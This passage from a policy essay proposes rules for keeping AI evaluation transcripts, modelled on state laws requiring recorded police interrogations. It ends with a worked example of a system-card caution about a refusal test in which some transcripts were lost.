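An evaluator could combine these proposals by keeping complete transcripts under gated access for any test that supports a decision to release a model, keeping an audit trail for other tests, and deleting dangerous or personal passages earlier than the surrounding text. This would preserve most of the evidence outsiders are likely to need and partly address the security and privacy objections.

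### Turning the recording statutes into an evaluation rule

The states that require police to record interrogations had to settle details that a rule for AI evaluations would also have to specify. The table lists each provision with a possible equivalent for AI evaluations.

| Provision | Interrogations | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Questioning in custody, in many states only about serious crimes | Any test whose results may support a release decision, a system card or a report to a regulator |
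| Completeness | From the warnings to the end, with any breaks explained | From the instructions to the grading, with gaps marked and every session listed |
| Exceptions | Equipment failure, a suspect's refusal, safety | Logging failure, reasoning that the provider withholds, passages too dangerous or private to keep |
| Retention period | Until appeals end (Illinois) or for the length of the sentence (Washington) | While the model is in use, plus five years |
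| Consequence of a gap | Exclusion of the statement or a caution to the jury | A ban on relying on the result, or a published caution |

The rule's trigger needs the most care. If it depended on the developer labeling a test "high-stakes", the developer could call the test exploratory instead. Hawaii's supreme court once worried that police would avoid a rule requiring recording only at the station by questioning people elsewhere. A trigger based on how the developer may use the results is harder to avoid. The trigger has to cover every run of the test, or the developer could cite the good runs and delete the bad ones. Since nobody knows in advance which results will be worth citing, the evaluator would have to log everything by default and decide later what it can delete.

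Alaska requires officers to explain each break on the recording. An evaluation log could similarly mark each crash, each restart and each point at which the software condensed the model's history.

The exceptions differ more, and the one for suspects who refuse to be recorded has no equivalent because a model cannot refuse. The most common gap would be written reasoning that the provider withholds, which an outside evaluator cannot fix. Delaware's requirement of a written explanation suits this case well because it lets the evaluator go ahead while warning readers about the gap.

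Washington's retention period follows the sensible principle that evidence should be kept for as long as the result affects someone. For a model, that means as long as people use it. New York abandoned a retention period of deployment plus five years, which would have required about seven years' storage for a model on the market for two. This formula does not work for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and their developers cannot end their use. A fixed period, such as the ten years in the European code, would be more practical for these models.

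The consequence of a gap in the record should depend on whether the evaluation's result is reassuring or alarming. Alaska's exclusion rule works against the police, who controlled the recorder. In an AI evaluation, the developer often controls the log, so if a missing transcript ruled out every result, a developer could get rid of an alarming one by deleting its transcript. The fairer equivalent is to stop the developer from relying on a reassuring result that nobody can check, while letting a regulator consider an alarming one with caution.

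A ban would need a regulator to enforce it, but existing law may already encourage developers to publish a caution. California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York will do so from January. Both states exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reported a safety result while knowing that many of the transcripts were gone might have trouble meeting that standard, though this reading, while plausible, is untested.

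### An example of a published caution

Suppose a developer tests whether its model will refuse 400 requests for help with biological weapons. The grading program records 392 refusals, and the system card reports a refusal rate of 98%. A storage fault has destroyed 60 of the transcripts. Under a rule modeled on Delaware's explanation and the Massachusetts jury instruction, the system card would have to say something like this:

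> The grading program recorded refusals in 392 of 400 sessions (98%). A storage fault on March 3 destroyed the transcripts of 60 sessions, including 58 that the program had marked as refusals. The instructions, settings and scores survive, but nobody can check whether the program graded these 60 sessions correctly, or whether the model gave harmful information before refusing. Human reviewers have confirmed 334 refusals in the remaining 340 transcripts. The refusal rate across all 400 sessions could therefore be anywhere from 83.5% to 98.5%. The developer has repeated the 60 requests with the same model version and kept the new transcripts, but these do not show what happened in the original sessions.

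The lower figure assumes that the model complied in all 60 missing sessions (334 of 400), and the higher figure assumes that it refused in all of them (394 of 400). If the fault deleted transcripts at random, the true refusal rate is probably close to the 98.2% in the surviving transcripts. If someone chose which transcripts to delete, the surviving ones are a poor guide to the true rate, and readers should take the lower figure seriously. The explanation of how the transcripts disappeared is therefore the most important part of the caution, and the storage system's records should be available to support it.
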